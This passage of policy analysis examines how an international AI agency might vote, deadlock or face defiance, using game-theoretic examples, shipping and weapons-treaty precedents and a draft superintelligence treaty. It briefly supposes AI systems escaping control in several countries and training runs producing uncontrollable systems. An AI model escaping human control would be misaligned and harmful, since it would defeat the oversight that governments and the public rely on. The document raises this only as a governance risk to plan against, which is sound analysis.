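An agency limited to rich allies might not need unanimity. Posner and Sykes expect states with similar interests to choose less demanding voting rules, and Forethought tentatively considers weighted voting feasible among Western allies. But such an agency would exclude China. Its members could still share research or test one another's models, though the United States would find it much harder to accept a limit that bound American companies and not Chinese ones.

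If the United States and China were the only members, each would judge a limit partly by whether it helped the other more. Koremenos and colleagues suggest that having more members can ease this worry and create more ways to balance gains and losses. For example, other countries could offer a frontier state access to their markets in return for accepting a limit, an offer the other frontier state might be unable to make. A universal body has this advantage only if its members have something to offer.

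The evidence on performance does not clearly favour either design. In a survey summarized by Forethought, people who work at international organizations said that consensus made organizations worse at solving problems, and that regional membership made them better at it than global membership did. These are opinions about existing organizations, and regional neighbours have more in common than the United States and China do.

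The most likely result, with perhaps 70 percent confidence, is that the United States and China would handle military risks and urgent incidents in small groups, while a larger body dealt with science, voluntary standards and access to technology. Existing arrangements look roughly like this. The forecast would be wrong if the United States joined a universal treaty with binding limits before accepting any such limit in a smaller group, or if China refused to discuss security risks unless the members of WAICO took part.

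### What a crisis could change

A serious accident could change these forecasts within weeks by making majority rule acceptable to a frontier state. In the example of ten limits, suppose an accident makes each of the nine useful limits worth 2 to the frontier state instead of 1. Under majority rule it would now gain 18 and lose 15, so it would join even without a veto. It would still prefer a veto, which would let it gain 18 and lose nothing. The result would depend on whether the other members refused to offer one, and in an emergency they would have little time to keep refusing.

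The kind of crisis also matters. If AI systems escaped control in several countries at once, the frontier states would share an interest in stopping them. If one of them used AI to attack the other, the victim might fear falling behind more than it feared the technology. If that fear doubled the victim's loss from the tenth limit to 30, it would lose 12 overall under majority rule, even with the other nine limits worth 2 each, and would insist on a veto as before.

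Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the United States and China to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and competition. A crisis in one of those areas would be the most likely to produce stronger rules. Governments would probably begin with an informal agreement, because ratifying a treaty takes time. They might let an agency impose a temporary pause by majority vote but require the consent of frontier states to extend it. If the United States and China accepted even a 30-day pause that others could impose on them, the forecast for binding limits would need revision.

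## Where an AI agency would most likely deadlock

An AI agency could fail in three ways. In a failed founding, states never agree on a voting rule, so the agency is never created. In a deadlock, states accept a rule but later find that the agency cannot act under it because no proposal gets enough votes. In defiance, the agency reaches a decision and a powerful member ignores it.

Deadlock in an existing body can delay the creation of new rules, as it did for AI weapons in November 2026. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, met in Geneva that month to consider negotiating a binding protocol on these weapons. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). At the end of the week, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate"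 in the final report. The conference agreed only to elaborate an "instrument" by consensus, without settling its legal status, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can decide by vote. In April 2025 its members approved a fuel standard and a charge on ships' emissions by 63 votes to 16. During the October meeting to adopt the plan, President Trump wrote that the United States would "not adhere to it in any way, shape, or form", S&P Global reported. His administration also threatened tariffs and sanctions, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. Members then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*.

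In December 2026 IMO members again did not vote on the plan. They instead approved a text that weakens the earlier measures (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision that divided members could complicate later work on regulations and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

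The IMO seems to have chosen deadlock partly because it feared defiance. American pressure was probably not the only cause. The shipping association BIMCO points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many states had already abstained in April.

### The gridlock interval

Every voting rule leaves a range of existing policies, called the gridlock interval, that no coalition has the votes to change. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) places the ends of this interval at the preferences of the two members whose votes decide whether a policy can move up or down. Any change to a policy between those points makes one of the two members worse off.

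In a hypothetical example, five states prefer limits on AI with strictness levels of 20, 35, 50, 60 and 80, and each prefers whichever of two levels is closer to its own. The current limit is 40. Three states want it stricter, which is enough to tighten it by simple majority but not if the change requires four votes or unanimity, because the states at 20 and 35 already find 40 too strict.

Now suppose technical progress lets companies do more within the same limits, so that the same text is only as strict as a level of 25. The state at 35 then wants a stricter rule too, so four of five can tighten it. A unanimous vote still can't, because the state at 20 prefers 25 to anything higher.

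| Votes needed | Gridlock interval | Can they tighten the rule at 40? | Can they tighten it at 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 only | yes | yes |
| 4 of 5 | 35 to 60 | no | yes |
| 5 of 5 | 20 to 80 | no | no |

If the text weakened by five points a year and the states met annually, they could first tighten it under a four-vote rule at the second meeting, when its effective strength had fallen to 30. Under unanimity, they could not tighten it until the fifth meeting, when its effective strength had fallen to 15. Even then, the state at 20 would reject anything above 25.

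A long wait can also end in a sudden jump in strictness. The state at 35 will accept an increase only to 37 when the text has the effect of a rule at 33, but it will accept anything up to 45, which is stricter than the original rule, once the effect has fallen to 25. Companies might find a series of small changes easier to plan for.

Technical change does not always divide states in this way. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* models rules that become less suited to the world over time, and its results contradict the usual account of gridlock. If new chips made an inspection method useless to all five states, they could replace it even under a unanimity rule. Deadlock is much more likely when at least one state gains from keeping the old text.

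### From deadlock to defiance

Lowering the threshold to three votes would end the deadlock in the example, but it might not produce a limit that every state obeys. Suppose the state at 20 gains 24 from the other states' restraint and loses 1 for each point of strictness above 20. If it breaks the limit, the others stop restraining themselves. It would obey a limit of 40, because it would lose 20 to keep the 24. Three votes could raise the limit to 50, which it would ignore because obeying would lose it 30.

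The four-vote rule can cause the same problem. Once the text has the same effect as a limit of 25, four states can raise the limit to 45, but the state at 20 will obey only a limit below 44. The others could stop at 43 to keep that state in, but the voting rule doesn't guarantee that they will.

Whether this matters depends on which state is at 20. If it has little AI industry, the others can go ahead without it. If it is a frontier state, a limit of 45 that it ignores may restrain AI development less than a limit of 25 that it obeys. In that case, loosening the voting rule would have produced a worse result than the deadlock.

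Outvoted states may also try to make a decision fail, rather than just ignore it. Schneider and Slantchev, in *Abiding by the Vote*, model members that can spend resources to do this. They cite the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which American maize exports to the EU fell from $211 million in 1997 to $0.5 million in 2005. The United States pressed other countries not to adopt similar rules, and threatened to cut off aid to African governments that kept such rules. A frontier state that lost a vote on AI could similarly pressure other members, for example by withholding chips.

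### The likeliest blockages

An AI agency would most likely deadlock over updating its technical limits. The next most likely causes, in order, are finding a frontier state in breach, sharing benefits and chip access, and admitting members or allotting seats. This ranking is a judgement based on how often each decision would arise, whether some member would gain from delay, and how easily the others could win its consent by offering something in return. There is perhaps a 65 percent chance that updates would cause more blocked decisions than any other matter.

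The agency would most likely deadlock over updating its limits, because it would need updates constantly and a state that wants weak limits would only have to wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Better algorithms would erode that limit, so the draft also restricts research into them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in the published version that advances in AI could still make the agreement less effective.

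Under the draft, the director of a technical body could tighten the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The related draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let a council majority make such changes, which would make deadlock less likely but defiance more likely.

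A frontier state might block an update even if it wanted a tighter limit at the time. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks means the state would gain 2 units from a tighter limit this year, but it would lose 1 unit from the same limit in each of the next three years. If it could not loosen the limit later without the others' consent, it would lose 1 unit overall, so it would vote no.

Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyse this problem, in which today's decision becomes tomorrow's default. They find that members with very similar preferences can behave as if they strongly disagreed, and that very patient members can reach complete gridlock. A higher voting threshold makes this worse because it requires more votes and also hardens members' positions. For an agency, patience makes outvoted states more willing to obey, as in *Self Enforcing Voting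 in International Organizations*, but it also makes states more reluctant to agree to anything they may be unable to undo.

Findings of breach would come up less often, but an accused frontier state would have much to lose. In the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs consensus in the council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. The draft partly compensates by having both countries gather their own intelligence. Any training run above 10²² operations would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

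The veto has opposite effects in these two procedures. Disagreement among the inspectors stops a training run from starting, whereas disagreement in the council keeps a suspected site closed to inspection. Founders who cannot remove a veto may therefore still be able to choose what happens when a state uses it.

A deadlock over a breach might also lead members to act outside the agency. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft would authorize members to respond to credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. They could use sanctions or, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks, which the council would review. If the council could not agree on whether a breach had occurred, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training models on rivals' outputs. Other governments might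 be unsure how far to trust similar evidence of a breach if it came from a single frontier state.

States' interests already clearly conflict over chips. The American licensing rule of November is meant to keep China from using computing power abroad. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or tighter export controls (US Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries if they meet reporting requirements. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) want the United States to rally its partners to keep chip-making machines from China as well.

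Developing countries, by contrast, have asked for shared pools of chips. A majority of them could vote to create a pool, but the vote would not oblige the United States to license the exports, so defiance is a greater danger here than deadlock. Members are less likely to deadlock over chip access than over updates and breaches because they can divide money and computing time in many ways, and willing suppliers can go ahead without the rest.

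Membership and seats come last mainly because frontier states would probably settle their own positions before joining. A serious dispute over seats would then stop the agency from being founded rather than deadlock it. The MIRI draft leaves open which states would join the United States and China on the council. Taiwan is also a difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China. The draft suggests an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

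Disputes about participation can still hold up other business. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats preparing for the Geneva conference on AI weapons expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organizations speak. A state that does not want to be seen opposing a treaty can use up negotiating time by arguing about who may speak.

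The ranking would change with the agency's design. If the treaty fixed the limits for a decade and the agency's only job were to inspect, it would be most likely to deadlock over whether a state had breached the treaty.

### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy for deadlock makes some states less willing to join or less willing to comply.

| Remedy | Main cost in participation | Main cost in compliance |
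|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates unless members object | states that expect to gain from outdated limits may stay out | a state may resist an update it never voted for |
| Expiry dates | states that want lasting limits get less from joining | states may prepare to exceed a limit they expect to lapse |
| Separate rules for routine and grave decisions | low, if frontier states can block grave decisions | members may reject a decision that they think used the wrong rule |
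| Narrow mandate | low for frontier states, but others may get too little in return | companies may move to activities outside the mandate |

The IMO has used automatic updates for about fifty years. Under tacit acceptance, a technical amendment takes effect on a known date, at least 16 months after adoption, unless enough members object. The emissions plan was supposed to take effect this way. But in October 2025 many members supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance instead, which would have made the date uncertain and perhaps kept the plan from ever taking effect. According to BIMCO, the meeting adjourned before voting on the proposal. States seem willing to let silence count as consent for small adjustments, but much less willing when a lot of money is at stake.

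The treaty could also include a formula that tightens the limits as methods improve. In the five-state example, the formula would keep the effect of the text at 40. Four votes could not change that level, so gridlock would preserve the limit instead of letting it weaken. But the state at 20 would foresee this before joining and might demand a lower starting level. The formula would also need a measure of technical progress that members trust.

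Delegation to technical staff is more flexible than a formula. Callander and Krehbiel show that members who cannot agree on any change to a rule may still agree to let an agency adjust it. Suppose changing a rule takes four votes of five, and the rule's effect is now at level 45 but will soon move 10 points up or down with equal probability. If a state's loss grows with the square of the distance between the effect and its preferred level, at least four of the five states would accept an agency that held the effect at any level between about 43.4 and 47.2. They would give up some influence over the level to avoid large swings.

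In their model, the rule can drift in either direction, but technical progress mostly weakens limits on computing power. If all five states knew that the level would fall by 10, four would still accept delegation, but only to an agency with a target between about 39.4 and 42.1. States that expected to gain from waiting would in effect demand a more lenient agency.

Delegation also works only if the members who dislike a later adjustment cannot reverse it alone. In the model, taking power back from the agency needs the same four votes, so a single opponent cannot do it. The technical body in the MIRI draft would lack this protection, because each council member could veto its decisions. Removing that veto would make updates easier, but the United States and China might then refuse to join.

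For money and chips, Schneider and Slantchev suggest a different kind of delegation. Members give resources to a neutral agent in advance, and the agent uses them only if a vote reaches the agreed threshold, so outvoted members cannot withhold their share. This does not depend on members' patience, but they must pay for the agent and give up their resources before they know how the vote will go. It would not work for limits on AI development, because a state cannot hand over its future restraint in advance.

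Expiry dates address the fear that a decision can't be undone. The frontier state in the earlier example would accept a tighter limit that lapsed after a year, because it would gain 2 and avoid the later losses. Dziuda and Loeper find that automatic expiry leaves members better off on average under fairly mild conditions.

The effect of expiry depends on what follows if members fail to agree on a new rule. Suppose the five states' limit expires and leaves no limit (a level of 0). The state at 20 would then accept anything below 40, so even a unanimous vote could restore almost the whole original limit. But if the talks failed, AI development would be unrestricted. A very strict fallback would remove that danger, but the state at 20 would probably not join a treaty that contained one. A periodic review, which IMO members are considering, keeps the old text in force, so it carries less risk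 but also puts less pressure on a state that likes that text.

Separate rules for routine and grave decisions suit states that would obey a majority on small matters but not on vital ones. Deciding which rule applies is difficult. A majority could call a burdensome new limit routine if it had the power to classify decisions, while giving that power to each frontier state would let any of them call every unwelcome update grave. An independent panel might help, but the frontier states would have to accept its members.

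A narrow mandate makes majority voting less threatening, but it gives members fewer concessions to trade. It may also become outdated quickly. The notes to the MIRI draft warn that a ban on machine learning alone could encourage researchers to develop other methods outside the definition. A narrow agency would then need an amendment, which is probably the decision its members would find hardest to agree on.

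### When blocking is useful

All of these remedies make sense only if the agency's decisions would usually be worth making. A veto can do good by blocking bad decisions. Governments might react to a false alarm by banning a harmless method, or a majority that depended on one frontier state for chips might adopt limits designed to hurt the other frontier state. A single state's veto would then protect others' interests as well as its own.

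Blocking power can also make members more cooperative. *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023) describes three states that vote on many proposals. In a version of their example, four proposals in five give one state a payoff of 5, another 1 and the third −3. The rest give one state 5 and each of the others −1. Each state is equally likely to be in any position, so every proposal is worth 1 to it on average. The states would do best if they all voted for every proposal, including those that hurt them.

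Suppose states agree to set aside their immediate interests when voting, and to go back to voting on those interests if any state breaks the agreement. Under unanimity, nothing would pass after a breach, because every proposal hurts at least one state. Under majority rule, the more common kind of proposal would still pass, so a breakdown would harm each state much less.

With a discount factor of 0.8, a state that votes no under unanimity could save 3 but would lose cooperation worth 4. Under majority rule, a state that votes against the rarer kind of proposal could save 1 and would lose cooperation worth only 0.8. The agreement therefore holds only under unanimity, because every state fears the paralysis that would follow a no vote.

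This argument works only if the states take turns losing. A frontier state that expected most limits to fall on its own companies would have little reason to vote for them in return for later favours. The case for a veto also assumes that states use it mainly against bad decisions, but a frontier state might use it against any decision that cost its companies money.

The case for a veto is stronger for actions that governments cannot undo, such as a military strike on a data centre or permission for a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system. Blocking either one leaves time to find out more. A veto over a thirty-day pause is much harder to justify, because a mistaken pause ends by itself, while blocking the pause lets training continue on a system that might be impossible to recall.
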